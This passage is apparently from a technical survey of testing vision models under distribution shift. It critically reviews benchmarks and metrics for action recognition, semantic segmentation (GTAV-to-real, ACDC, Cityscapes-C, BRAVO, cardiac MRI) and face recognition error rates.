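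In *Mimetics*, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) measured how well a model can recognize actions from the setting alone by covering the people in Kinetics videos with grey boxes. A network with 74.5% accuracy on the original videos still reached 38.7% on the covered ones. Another network, trained only on covered videos, scored 65.7% on the originals.

Weinzaepfel and Rogez slightly overstate when they describe the second network as one that had never seen a human. Their detector found nobody in 15.3% of the Kinetics videos, often when only a head or hands were visible, and the boxes also show where a person moves. Still, a drop of less than nine points means the surroundings are enough for most of the correct answers on Kinetics.

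The Mimetics test set has 713 clips of people miming 50 Kinetics actions, such as playing the violin. An ordinary network with 74.5% accuracy on Kinetics scored 8.6% on Mimetics. A network that receives optical flow, the estimated motion of each pixel between frames, scored 11.8%. SIP-Net, which uses features from a model of body posture, scored 14.2%. It did better than the ordinary network on actions with large objects, such as instruments (17.5% against 6.7%), but slightly worse on actions with small objects or none (9.0% against 11.2%).

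The missing scene explains only part of the fall to 8.6%. Mime artists exaggerate their gestures, and the ordinary network scored 4.9% on their clips but 9.8% on everyone else's. The models also had to choose among 400 classes, several of which look almost the same when mimed, such as eating different foods. Training SIP-Net on only the 50 relevant classes raised its score from 14.2% to 25.1%.

*Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (2025) found the same weakness in models that answer in text. All of them answered multiple-choice questions about ordinary footage almost perfectly, but the best one on mimed actions, Gemini 1.5 Flash from 2024, was right just over half the time. People's accuracy was only 0.4% lower on mimed actions than on ordinary footage.

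A tester can also keep the real action and replace the background. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, made the SCUBA videos by calculating each new frame from the original frame x_t:

new frame = m_t ⊙ x_t + (1 − m_t) ⊙ z

Here m_t is a mask that is 1 on the actor and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and z is a new background that stays the same throughout the video. The backgrounds are photographs of places, computer-generated paintings or wavy stripes. A model that ignores the setting should do well on SCUBA.

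SCUBA videos still show the actor's clothes and equipment, so a model could recognize cycling from the helmet. To test for this, Li and colleagues made SCUFO, in which each video repeats a single SCUBA frame. Nothing moves, so high accuracy on SCUFO means the model relies on the actor's appearance. The results below are for TSM, a convolutional network, and Swin-T, a transformer.

| Source of the videos | Network | Original test set | SCUBA | SCUFO |
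|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | TSM | 71.1% | 37.4% | 17.2% |
| Kinetics-400 | Swin-T | 74.0% | 41.7% | 18.2% |
| HMDB51 | TSM | 70.4% | 38.0% | 19.2% |
| HMDB51 | Swin-T | 73.9% | 43.9% | 20.5% |
| UCF101 | TSM | 94.6% | 25.6% | 4.2% |
| UCF101 | Swin-T | 96.2% | 42.3% | 5.8% |

Replacing the backgrounds lowered the networks' accuracy by 30 to 69 points. People could still confirm the labelled action in 85% to 96% of the SCUBA videos, so the edited videos usually still showed it. But their task was easier than the networks', because they only had to say whether a video showed a given action. The networks' accuracies before and after the change also come from different sets of videos. For HMDB51, the original score covers the full test set, but only 256 test videos had masks.

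*ALBAR* (2025) points out another problem with the UCF101 masks: they are rectangular boxes, so they carry some of the old background into the new video. A model that relies on the background can still use it, so the UCF101 drop may be too small. *ALBAR* provides a corrected version with masks that follow the actor's outline.

Running only SCUBA or only SCUFO can mislead. FAME, a training method that swaps backgrounds, raised Swin-T's accuracy on the Kinetics version of SCUBA from 41.7% to 48.8%. Its SCUFO accuracy also rose, from 18.2% to 21.3%, so part of the gain may come from more attention to clothes and equipment. Li and colleagues combine the tests in contrasted accuracy, which counts a video only if the model is right on the SCUBA version and wrong on the SCUFO version.

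StillMix, a method proposed in the same paper, blends training videos with still frames from which an image classifier can easily guess the action. It raised Swin-T's contrasted accuracy from 25.9% to 39.4% and left accuracy on the original videos almost unchanged. However, StillMix trains a network to disregard still frames, and SCUFO consists of still frames. On ARAS, a set of real videos with rare scenes, accuracy rose only from 60.2% to 62.5%.

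### Holding out a place, an activity or a kind of actor

The same leave-one-domain-out procedure works for videos as for images. Four tests cover different shifts:

| Test | Domains | Clips | Classes | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF to HMDB, or the reverse | 2 datasets | 3,809 | 12 | Source of the videos |
| EPIC-Kitchens splits | 3 kitchens | 10,094 | 8 | Lighting, layout and clutter |
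| HAC | Humans, animals, cartoons | 3,381 | 7 | Kind of actor and visual style |
| ARGO1M | 73 combinations of activity and location | 1,050,371 | 60 | Activity and location together |

In the UCF and HMDB test, a model trains on 12 classes in one dataset and is tested on the same classes in the other. As with the photograph collections in VLCS, a drop in accuracy can't be traced to a single cause. Published scores labelled "UCF→HMDB" do not always measure domain generalization. Li and colleagues report 45.0% for TSM, but they trained its final layer on labelled HMDB51 videos, which is transfer learning.

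EPIC-Kitchens consists of first-person videos of people cooking. *Towards Multimodal Domain Generalization with Few Labels* (2026) lists its eight actions as put, take, open, close, wash, cut, mix and pour. *SimMMDG* (2023) introduced HAC, whose actions include sleeping, swimming and watching television. Its human clips come from Kinetics-600, so a network pretrained on Kinetics may already have trained on some of them. *Advances in Multimodal Adaptation and Generalization* (2025) lists CharadesEgo, for shifts between first-person and third-person views, and ActorShift, for shifts between humans and animals.

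*What can a cook in Italy teach a mechanic in India?* (Plizzari, Perrett and colleagues, 2023) introduces ARGO1M, which is built from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos. People cut with a knife when cooking and with pliers when building, so a new activity changes the tools and movements as well as the background. ARGO1M has ten test splits, such as gardening in Pennsylvania and cooking in Japan. For the gardening split, the training set contains no gardening videos and no videos from Pennsylvania.

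ERM averaged 21.8% accuracy over the ten splits, compared with 10.8% for random guessing. CORAL reached 22.9%, and CIR, the best method, reached 25.2%. CIR represents each clip as a weighted mixture of other clips and trains these mixtures to match written descriptions of the action. Without the descriptions, it still scored 24.8%.

The 21.8% reflects the difficulty of the task and the use of fixed features from a model pretrained on Kinetics, as well as the shift. Plizzari and colleagues isolated the shift by returning some of the missing videos to the training set. For shopping in India, other videos from India helped, but shopping videos from elsewhere did not. For arts and crafts in Italy, videos of the same activity elsewhere recovered 40% of the drop, while other Italian videos didn't help. A company expanding to a new country therefore can't assume that its model needs local footage.

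### Nine methods under one protocol

Videos often come with sound, and some models also use optical flow. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* compares nine training methods for such combined inputs, including ERM, in its testbed MMDG-Bench. Of the six datasets, two are for action recognition (EPIC-Kitchens and HAC), three cover speakers' sentiment and one covers motor faults. Every method gets the same splits, 11 hyperparameter settings and training-domain validation, and the final scores are averaged over several seeds. The study involved training 7,402 networks.

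The table gives average accuracy over three held-out domains. The reference model was trained on the test domain, so its accuracy indicates how hard the videos are without a shift.

| Inputs | EPIC-Kitchens: ERM | Best method | Reference | HAC: ERM | Best method | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video and audio | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 92.8% |
| Video and flow | 62.9% | 67.2% (MBCD) | 75.6% | 68.1% | 71.3% (MOOSA) | 92.0% |
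| Audio and flow | 57.3% | 63.0% (MOOSA) | 69.2% | 55.6% | 58.8% (MBCD) | 80.3% |
| All three | 63.0% | 68.1% (SimMMDG) | 74.5% | 67.9% | 71.4% (CMRF) | 91.7% |

On these two action recognition datasets, 60 of the 64 averages for the eight specialized methods are higher than ERM's. Comparing ERM with the best method in each row would overstate the gains, because nobody could have known before the test which method that would be, but MOOSA beat ERM in all eight comparisons, by 1.9 to 5.6 points. The study's conclusion that specialized methods bring only marginal gains and that ERM often matches or beats them is therefore too pessimistic for action recognition. It fits the sentiment datasets better, where MOOSA led ERM by one point and several methods did worse than ERM.

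Comparing ERM with the reference model also changes which domains seem most affected by the shift. With video and audio, ERM had its lowest EPIC-Kitchens score, 57.5%, in the first kitchen. The reference model reached only 60.2% there, so most of the errors would occur without a shift. In the other two kitchens ERM was 15 to 16 points below the reference, and on HAC's cartoons it was 35 points below.

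Training ERM on one kitchen instead of two lowered its average score with video and audio from 59.8% to 51.3%.

The study then damaged or removed one input in HAC, using models trained on video and audio:

- Wind noise in the audio cost all methods except SimMMDG between 0.8 and 4.2 points.
- Blur in the video cost 8.0 to 12.8 points.
- Removing the audio cost 0.3 to 3.2 points. With humans as the test domain, most methods did better without it.
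- Removing the video cost 36.5 to 43.9 points.

SimMMDG ranked second on clean inputs but seventh under corruption, so the ranking on clean inputs isn't a reliable way to choose a method for equipment that may fail. Randomly withholding one input during training reduced the drop in performance when an input was missing at test time.

### Web-trained models on HAC and EPIC-Kitchens

In the same study, the large CLIP model ViT-L/14 scored 91.1% on HAC without training on it. That is 20 points above the best method trained on HAC's other domains and close to the reference model's 92.8%. On EPIC-Kitchens, CLIP scored only 33.0%, compared with 59.8% for ERM. The best general-purpose model on EPIC-Kitchens was the smaller of two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a 2025 model that answers in text, which scored 39.7%.

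CLIP was built for still images, so its HAC score suggests that a model needs little information about movement to tell swimming from watching television. Cartoons and animals are also common on the web and may not be new to CLIP. In a kitchen, by contrast, a single frame of a hand on a cupboard door could show either "open" or "close". A high HAC score is therefore good evidence that a model can handle a change of style, but not that it can use information about movement.

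### Choices for the tester

1. **Whether the task needs movement.** Run an image model on single frames first. Li and colleagues cite a network that reached 83% on UCF101 with only three frames per video in training. If still frames are enough, add a test such as SSv2, in which order matters.
2. **How to sample frames.** Report the number of frames, their spacing and the number of clips per video. A model that uses a few widely spaced frames can miss a short action, and it may also be less affected when neighbouring frames change places.
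3. **What counts as one example.** Keep all clips from one video on the same side of the split, and all clips from one person or place if the model will meet new ones. Calculate the margin of error from the number of videos, not clips.
4. **Which answers to allow.** Use the list of actions that the product will use, for ordinary and shifted videos alike.
5. **How to select the model.** EPIC-Kitchens and HAC have only three domains each, so cross-validation has the same drawback as on Colored MNIST. *MER-DG* (2026) follows the usual practice for both datasets, which is training-domain validation.
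6. **Which inputs may fail.** If the product has a microphone as well as a camera, measure accuracy with each one switched off, and include a model that uses video alone.
7. **What to compare with.** If labelled videos from the new place are available, train a reference model on some of them and test both models on the rest.

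## Testing segmentation

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. A 2048 × 1024 photograph has about two million pixels, most of which belong to large surfaces such as road, buildings and sky. The usual score therefore has to prevent these surfaces from outweighing small objects.

### Mean intersection over union

For each class c, the tester counts three kinds of pixel over the whole test set. True positives (TP) belong to the class and have the right label, false positives (FP) have the label but belong to another class, and false negatives (FN) belong to the class but have another label. The intersection over union (IoU) and its mean over C classes (mIoU) are:

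IoU_c = TP_c / (TP_c + FP_c + FN_c)

mIoU = (1/C) Σ_c IoU_c

Suppose a test set has 29,500 road pixels and 1,500 pedestrian pixels. A model labels 28,500 road pixels correctly and mislabels the other 1,000 as pedestrian. It labels 1,000 pedestrian pixels correctly and mislabels the other 500 as road. The IoU is 28,500/30,000, or 95%, for road and 1,000/2,500, or 40%, for pedestrians. The mIoU is the average of the two, 67.5%, so both classes count equally even though pedestrians fill far fewer pixels.

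Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labeled correctly, is 29,500/31,000, or 95.2%. A model that labeled every pixel "road" would have the same pixel accuracy without finding any pedestrians, but its mIoU would be only 47.6%.

IoU is also stricter for small objects. If a model draws a 100 × 100 square one pixel too far to the right, the IoU is 98%. The same mistake on a 10 × 10 square gives 82%.

### From a video game to real streets

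Labelling every pixel by hand is slow, so researchers often train on computer-generated street scenes, which come with labels. The standard test for domain generalization works as follows:

1. Take a pretrained encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features, and add a decoder that turns the features into a label for each pixel.
2. Train on GTAV, a set of 24,966 labelled images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V.
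3. Map the labels of all datasets to 19 shared classes.
4. Run the same model on the validation images of three real datasets: 500 from Cityscapes, 1,000 from BDD100K and 2,000 from Mapillary Vistas.
5. Calculate the mIoU on each dataset and average the three.

The table compares a baseline that uses ordinary training with three methods, TLDR, Rein and RecycleLoRA. The baseline comes from *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues, 2026). The TLDR scores come from *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025), which compares over 40 methods. *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Rein. *RecycleLoRA* (2026) has the highest average among recent results for training on GTAV alone.

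| Method | Encoder | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | ResNet-101 | 28.7% | 24.8% | 37.9% | 30.5% |
| TLDR (2023) | ResNet-101 | 47.6% | 44.9% | 48.8% | 47.1% |
| Rein (2023) | DINOv2-Large | 66.4% | 60.4% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| RecycleLoRA (2026) | DINOv2-Large | 73.0% | 61.8% | 72.1% | 69.0% |

TLDR gives the game images the style of ImageNet photographs. Schwonberg and Gottschalk object that such methods use real images in a test that is supposed to exclude them, and so have an advantage over methods that use only game images.

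Rein leaves the encoder's own weights unchanged and trains small modules between its layers, with about 1% as many parameters. Each module compares the features at every position in the image with a set of learned vectors and uses the result to adjust the features before the next layer. RecycleLoRA builds on LoRA, which adds the product of two narrow matrices to each weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

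Only B and A change in training. RecycleLoRA initializes them from directions that contribute little to the pretrained weights, so that training disturbs less of what the encoder learned in pretraining. A second, smaller pair of matrices adjusts the important directions at half the learning rate. Ordinary LoRA averaged 66.9% in the same comparison, so these changes added about two points.

The baseline score depends on details unrelated to domain generalization. When Eisenhardt and colleagues replaced the decoder on a ResNet-50, the score with ordinary training rose from 24.8% to 31.5%. Adding random changes in brightness, contrast and colour then raised it to 37.9%. A method compared with the weakest of these baselines can therefore appear to gain 13 points from a newer decoder and a standard augmentation alone.

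### How much comes from the encoder

Wei and colleagues froze DINOv2-Large and trained only a decoder on GTAV. Without any domain generalization technique, the model averaged 61.1%, 14 points above TLDR. The decoder, Mask2Former, was also newer than the one usually used with ResNets, so the encoder may not account for the whole difference.

*Rein++* (2025), which extends Rein, uses the same decoder with every encoder, so the comparison is cleaner. The table gives the average over the three real datasets after training on GTAV. Rein-G is the updated version of Rein.

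| Encoder | Parameters | Fully fine-tuned | Frozen | With Rein-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Large | 0.3 billion | 53.0% | 52.9% | 59.2% |
| EVA02 Large | 0.3 billion | 62.5% | 58.9% | 64.5% |
| DINOv2 Large | 0.3 billion | 61.7% | 65.6% | 67.5% |
| DINOv2 Giant | 1.1 billion | 62.0% | 65.1% | 68.4% |
| Radio Giant | 1.1 billion | 66.4% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
| InternVL-C | 6 billion | not run | 61.1% | 66.8% |

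With Rein-G, CLIP and DINOv2 encoders of the same size differ by 8.3 points. Going from DINOv2 Large to Giant adds only 0.9 points, and the largest encoder does worse than DINOv2 Large. Pretraining therefore matters more than size. Where both a frozen and a fully fine-tuned baseline are available, Rein-G beats the better one by 1.9 to 6.2 points. Which baseline is better depends on the encoder, so a fair test of a new method needs both.

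Rein's lead over the frozen DINOv2-Large encoder was 3.2 points in the original study but 1.9 in *Rein++*. The frozen encoder scored 61.1% in the original study and 65.6% in *Rein++*, while full fine-tuning scored 61.7% in both. *Rein++* attributes slightly higher scores to a larger test resolution on Cityscapes, but that can't explain why the frozen encoder also gained 3.9 points on BDD100K and 5.0 on Mapillary.

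The best methods' scores are now too close to rank. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (Bai, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) reports 68.6% for SIFR, which combines frozen CLIP and DINOv2 encoders. The paper presents this as the best result, but its comparison leaves out RecycleLoRA, which scored 0.35 points higher. Neither lead means much, because when Eisenhardt and colleagues repeated their ResNet-18 experiments three times, the average typically had a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.9 points.

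The choice of training data can have a larger effect than the choice of method. In *Rein++*, adding the synthetic datasets Synthia and UrbanSyn to GTAV raised the score of DINOv2-Large with Rein-G from 70.7% to 78.4% on Cityscapes and from 70.8% to 74.9% on Mapillary. On BDD100K, the score rose only from 61.1% to 61.5%, so testing on Cityscapes alone would have overstated the benefit of the extra data.

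Most of these models also score lowest on BDD100K, although a change of city barely affected the simpler task of detecting which objects are present. The low scores may partly reflect difficult images, since SIFR reached 62.5% on BDD100K after training on GTAV and still only 67.6% after training on real images from Cityscapes.

Wei and colleagues reached 78.4% on Cityscapes using the three synthetic datasets, and say they did so "without accessing any real urban-scene datasets". This is true of their fine-tuning, but DINOv2's large pretraining collection may well contain photographs of streets.

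### Fog, night, rain and snow

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) contains 4,006 driving images, divided equally among fog, night, rain and snow. Of these, 1,600 are for training, 406 for validation and 2,000 for testing. In domain generalization, the model usually trains on Cityscapes instead.

Each image taken in bad conditions comes with a photograph of the same scene in normal conditions. Differences between a model's predictions on the two therefore depend less on whether one street is harder than another. However, the labels are for the image in bad conditions, and cars and pedestrians will have moved between the two photographs, so the pairs are more useful for roads and buildings than for traffic.

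Some parts of a dark or foggy image are too unclear for a person to label with certainty. ACDC provides masks that separate these regions from clear ones. Testers can use them to check whether a model's errors are concentrated in the uncertain regions and whether its confidence falls there. Sakaridis and colleagues call the second task uncertainty-aware segmentation. A car should slow down if a dark patch might not be road, so a confident label there is worse than a low-confidence one, even if the confident label happens to be correct.

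The scores below are for training on Cityscapes. RobustNet is an older method with a ResNet, and HGFormer uses a transformer.

| Model | Source of the scores | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustNet | Bai and colleagues | 64.3% | 24.3% | 56.0% | 49.8% |
| HGFormer | Both papers | 69.9% | 52.7% | 72.0% | 68.6% |
| Rein | Wei and colleagues | 76.4% | 70.6% | 78.2% | 79.5% |
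| Rein | Bai and colleagues | 79.5% | 55.9% | 72.5% | 70.6% |
| SIFR | Bai and colleagues | 83.7% | 57.9% | 74.2% | 75.3% |

Night is the hardest condition in every row, and an average over the four would hide RobustNet's 24.3%.

The two sets of scores for Rein differ by almost 15 points at night. Wei and colleagues used the official test images, while Bai and colleagues don't specify which part of ACDC they used. Different images could explain the gap, but both papers report identical scores for HGFormer. SIFR beats Rein in all four conditions if we use one set of Rein's scores, but loses in three if we use the other, so these results don't establish that SIFR is better in bad weather.

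Testers also need to know how a paper combined results across conditions. Wei and colleagues report an mIoU of 77.6% for Rein on all the test images together, but the scores for the four conditions average 76.2%. They calculated the first figure by pooling pixels from all the conditions before dividing intersection by union, so a rare class has less influence in conditions where it hardly appears.

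ACDC is also popular for domain adaptation, which is an easier setting. *ICM* (2026) does domain adaptation with a DINOv3 encoder and reports a gain of more than 1.9 points over earlier methods.

### Corrupted Cityscapes

Noise and blur change a pixel's colour but not what it shows, so a tester can corrupt labelled images and keep the labels. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Kamann and Rother (2019) did this with Cityscapes and two general datasets, PASCAL VOC 2012 and ADE20K, using ImageNet-C's corruptions and some of their own. Besides mIoU, they report two measures adapted from ImageNet-C's corruption errors, with 1 − mIoU in place of the error rate and a reference segmentation model in place of AlexNet.

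One study compared versions of a single architecture, DeepLabV3+. According to *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers* (2020), it found that common design choices affect robustness and that more complex encoders increase it. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) points out that a study of a single architecture is limited, and extends the test to newer ones such as Mask2Former and InternImage.

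Cityscapes-C, a later set of the same kind, has 16 corruptions. It omits ImageNet-C's elastic distortion, which would move objects away from their labels. At the highest severity, Wei and colleagues report an average mIoU of 60.0% for Rein and 59.4% for HGFormer. The two models look equally robust, but their scores on single corruptions are very different:

| Corruption | HGFormer | Rein |
|---|---|---|
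| Gaussian noise | 27.2% | 6.2% |
| Shot noise | 32.9% | 13.1% |
| Impulse noise | 35.7% | 23.0% |
| JPEG compression | 53.6% | 68.8% |
| Snow | 55.4% | 63.8% |
| Fog | 75.5% | 79.5% |

Rein is better on most of the 16 corruptions but almost useless under strong Gaussian noise. This is consistent with its high scores at night on ACDC, because a dark street photographed with a good camera may have little noise. For a tester whose camera is noisy in low light, the noise scores are more relevant than the average.

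### BRAVO: accuracy, confidence and unknown objects

A car that segments a street also has to know when its labels are unreliable and when something on the road belongs to none of its classes. The BRAVO challenge of 2024 scored all three abilities. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, describe two tracks. In the first, models could train only on Cityscapes. In the second, they could train on any of seven permitted driving datasets. The test images came from six sources:

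- ACDC.
- SegmentMeIfYouCan, real photographs with objects that rarely appear on roads.
- 500 Cityscapes scenes with artificial raindrops on the lens.
- 308 with artificial light flares.
- 329 with random backgrounds in place of road and pavement.
- 656 with inserted objects from 26 unfamiliar classes.

The semantic score covers pixels with a valid label. It combines mIoU with five measures of confidence, such as the difference between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. The OOD score measures whether low confidence separates the pixels of unfamiliar objects from the rest. The BRAVO index is the harmonic mean of the semantic score S and the OOD score O:

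BRAVO = 2SO / (S + O)

The harmonic mean penalizes a low score on either part. An entry called PhyFea had a semantic score of 66.3 and an OOD score of 22.5, so its index was 33.6, while an ordinary average would be 44.4.

The challenge attracted nearly 100 submissions. The best, DINOv2 with a simple linear decoder, was trained only on Cityscapes and scored 77.9. The next best team in that track reached 61.2, and the best entry in the second track 62.6. Vu and colleagues were surprised that more training datasets didn't help. The winners of the two tracks used different encoders, though, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the data, as training one model both ways would.

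Replacing the linear decoder with Mask2Former on the largest DINOv2 encoder shows why mIoU isn't enough:

| Decoder | mIoU | Semantic score | OOD score | BRAVO index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 77.6% | 70.0 | 83.4 | 76.1 |
| Mask2Former | 78.2% | 49.7 | 92.1 | 64.5 |

Mask2Former was slightly better at labelling pixels and clearly better at finding unknown objects, but its confidence was a poor indicator of its mistakes on familiar ones. A tester who only needs to detect unknown objects might prefer it despite its lower index.

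One of the confidence measures, AUPR-Error, also favours inaccurate models. It measures how well low confidence identifies wrong pixels, which is easier when many pixels are wrong. A small network pretrained on ImageNet, with an mIoU of 44.9%, scored 54.7 on it, while the winning model, with an mIoU of 76.7%, scored 40.0. This partly explains why the smallest DINOv2 encoder had almost the same semantic score as the largest (69.1 and 70.0), although its mIoU was 11 points lower. Testers should read the separate measures before relying on the index.

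### Heart scans from different machines

In medicine, a change of scanner can alter the contrast and sharpness of an image while the anatomy stays the same. M&Ms, a dataset from a 2020 challenge, contains heart MRI scans of 375 patients from six hospitals in Spain, Germany and Canada, taken with scanners from four manufacturers. Clinicians outlined the cavity of the left ventricle, the muscle around it and the cavity of the right ventricle.

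The training set has 150 labelled patients from two manufacturers and 25 unlabelled patients from a third. Another 200 patients, 50 from each of four manufacturers, are for validation and testing. The collection covers three settings: an ordinary test on the first two manufacturers, domain adaptation on the third and domain generalization on the fourth. Averaging scores across all four manufacturers would mix these settings. Even separate scores for each manufacturer don't isolate the effect of the scanner, since hospitals also differ in their patients and in how their clinicians draw outlines.

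Medical studies usually report the Dice score, which contains the same information as IoU for a single structure:

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU)

A high Dice score can hide a clinically serious error. Doctors use the outlines to calculate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. If its volume is 150 ml when full and 75 ml after contraction, the ejection fraction is (150 − 75)/150, or 50%. Now suppose a model makes one of two mistakes:

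| Model's mistake | Volume when full | Volume after contraction | Dice scores | Ejection fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both outlines 10% too small | 135 ml | 67.5 ml | 0.95 and 0.95 | 50% |
| First 10% too small, second 10% too large | 135 ml | 82.5 ml | 0.95 and 0.95 | 39% |

The Dice scores in the two cases are the same to two decimals. The errors cancel out in the first case, but in the second they lower the patient's result from roughly normal to below 40%, a common threshold for heart failure with reduced pumping. A new scanner could cause the second kind of error if blurred edges affect the small, contracted ventricle differently from the full one.

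A tester should therefore calculate the quantity that doctors will use and report its error for each scanner, including the share of patients whom the error moves across a treatment threshold. It also helps to report the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point on one outline to the nearest point on the other. A stray patch far from the heart barely changes the Dice score but produces a large Hausdorff distance.

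### Faults that change the score

Segmentation datasets don't always label the same classes. Synthia lacks three of the usual 19: terrain, truck and train. Schwonberg and Gottschalk note that papers therefore average over 16 classes for Synthia and 19 for GTAV. In *Rein++*, the frozen DINOv2-Large encoder scored 68.1% on Cityscapes after training on GTAV. Over Synthia's 16 classes, the same predictions would score 71.6%. Datasets may also define the same label differently. For example, "rider" may cover the cyclist alone or both the cyclist and the bicycle. Before training, a tester should write down how every label maps to the shared list and which pixels the score ignores.

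In *Semantic Self-adaptation*, Bahmani, Hahn and colleagues (2022) found that an earlier study had chosen a separate model for each target dataset and that others had tuned hyperparameters on the test domains. They ask researchers to test one model on several domains, choose it without using any test images and name the validation set. They used WildDash, another driving dataset, for their own validation.

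Bai and colleagues' tuning of SIFR still amounts to oracle selection. They tried four sizes for one part of the method on BDD100K and Mapillary, the datasets on which they report its results, and kept the best. After training on Cityscapes, that size averaged 73.0%, while the other three averaged between 72.0% and 72.5%. The best competing method had 72.0%, so at least half of SIFR's lead depends on the choice of size.

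The survey *Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023) asks why somebody who has target labels for choosing a model wouldn't also train on them. Wei and colleagues raised their score on Cityscapes from 78.4% to 82.5% by adding a sixteenth of its training set, about 186 labelled images, to their three synthetic datasets.

Mean IoU (mIoU) can hide poor results on rare classes and small objects. Full fine-tuning of DINOv2-Large on GTAV gave an mIoU of 65.7% on Cityscapes, 2.4 points less than freezing the encoder. But the IoU for trains was 61.3% with full fine-tuning and only 35.0% with the frozen encoder, so a tram depot operator would choose full fine-tuning despite its lower mIoU. With 19 classes, the difference on trains alone changes the mIoU by 1.4 points, more than the gap between many competing methods.

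Averaging over cities also hides differences between them. If trams run in only one of ten cities, the pooled score for the train class comes from that city alone, and a model can fail on pedestrians in one city without lowering the overall score much. Scores for each class in each city reveal both problems.

Even a single class's IoU can be high when the model misses most objects in that class, because IoU is calculated from pixels. If a model finds one nearby pedestrian of 20,000 pixels and misses nine distant ones of 200 pixels each, the IoU is 20,000/21,800, or 92%. For a safety test, the share of individual pedestrians found, grouped by distance, is more informative.

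## Testing face recognition

An object classifier picks from classes it learned in training, but a face recognition system has to judge whether two photographs show the same person, even if that person was not in its training set. The person might be a bank's new customer or a newly wanted suspect. Every test should therefore use new people, and a test of distribution shift also changes something else, such as the camera, the time between the two photographs or the population.

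### From two photographs to a decision

A network turns each photograph into an embedding, typically a vector of 512 numbers. During training, it learns to sort photographs of thousands of people by name, which pulls the embeddings of one person together and pushes those of different people apart. Developers then discard the final layer, which holds the names. To compare two photographs, the system calculates the cosine similarity s of their embeddings and accepts them as showing the same person if s is at least a threshold T.

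One-to-one verification compares a face with a single stored photograph, as a passport gate does. It has two error rates, the false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR):

FMR(T) = different-person pairs with s ≥ T / all different-person pairs

FNMR(T) = same-person pairs with s < T / all same-person pairs

A higher threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so neither rate means much alone. For example, a system that rejects everybody has an FMR of zero. Testers usually fix the FMR and report the FNMR at that threshold. Academic papers often give the same information as a true accept rate (1 − FNMR) at a fixed false accept rate.

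One-to-many search compares a new photograph, the probe, with a database of N stored photographs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests both kinds of system, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) distinguishes two uses of search. In investigation, there is no threshold, and a person examines the closest candidates. In identification, the system returns only candidates above a threshold. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return somebody anyway. If every comparison carries the same independent risk,

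FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

If a search compares a face with each photograph in a database separately, a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million gives a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.1% for 1,000 photographs and 63% for a million. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that some search algorithms don't work this way, so testers have to measure their FPIR directly.

### How a shift breaks a threshold

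Suppose a threshold gives one false match per 100,000 comparisons between different people in the group used to set it, and ten per 100,000 in another group. A million such comparisons in each group would then yield 10 false matches in the first and 100 in the second.

A small increase in the similarity scores of different-person pairs can raise the false match rate tenfold. If these scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08, a threshold of 0.34 gives about one false match in 100,000 comparisons. In a group whose scores average 0.044 higher, the same threshold gives about one in 10,000. Raising the threshold to about 0.38 would restore the original rate for that group, but the system would then reject more same-person pairs.

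The choice of image pairs showing different people also matters. In most random pairs, the two people differ in sex, age or ethnicity and are easy to tell apart. A threshold set on such pairs will produce more false matches when an impostor resembles the person they claim to be, or when most people in the database come from one population.

Measuring a low false match rate (FMR) takes many comparisons. If n independent comparisons produce no false match, the true rate is probably below 3/n. A test with 3,000 pairs of images of different people can therefore show only that the rate is below about one in 1,000, which is far too high for a large database. Comparisons that reuse the same people aren't independent, so even millions of pairs from a few hundred people give less certainty than the same number of independent pairs would.

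### Public test sets

| Test set | What changes | Size | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Very little; web photographs from the news | 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, 6,000 pairs | Share of pairs judged correctly |
| CFP-FP | Frontal view against profile | 500 people, 7,000 pairs | Same |
| CPLFW | Pose | 6,000 pairs | Same |
| AgeDB | Age, with 30 years between photographs in the usual version | 16,488 photographs of 568 people, 6,000 pairs | Same |
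| CALFW | Age | 6,000 pairs | Same |
| IJB-C | Image quality, with photographs and video frames mixed | 3,531 people, about 15.7 million comparisons | True accept rate at a fixed FMR |
| TinyFace | Resolution, about 20 × 16 pixels per face | 169,403 images, 5,139 named people | Share of searches whose top candidate is right |
| RFW | Ethnic group | Four groups of about 3,000 people and 6,000 pairs each | Share of pairs judged correctly, by group |
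| BRIAR | Distance up to 1,000 metres, and camera height | About 1,000 people, 350,000 photographs, 1,300 hours of video | True accept rate at a fixed FMR |

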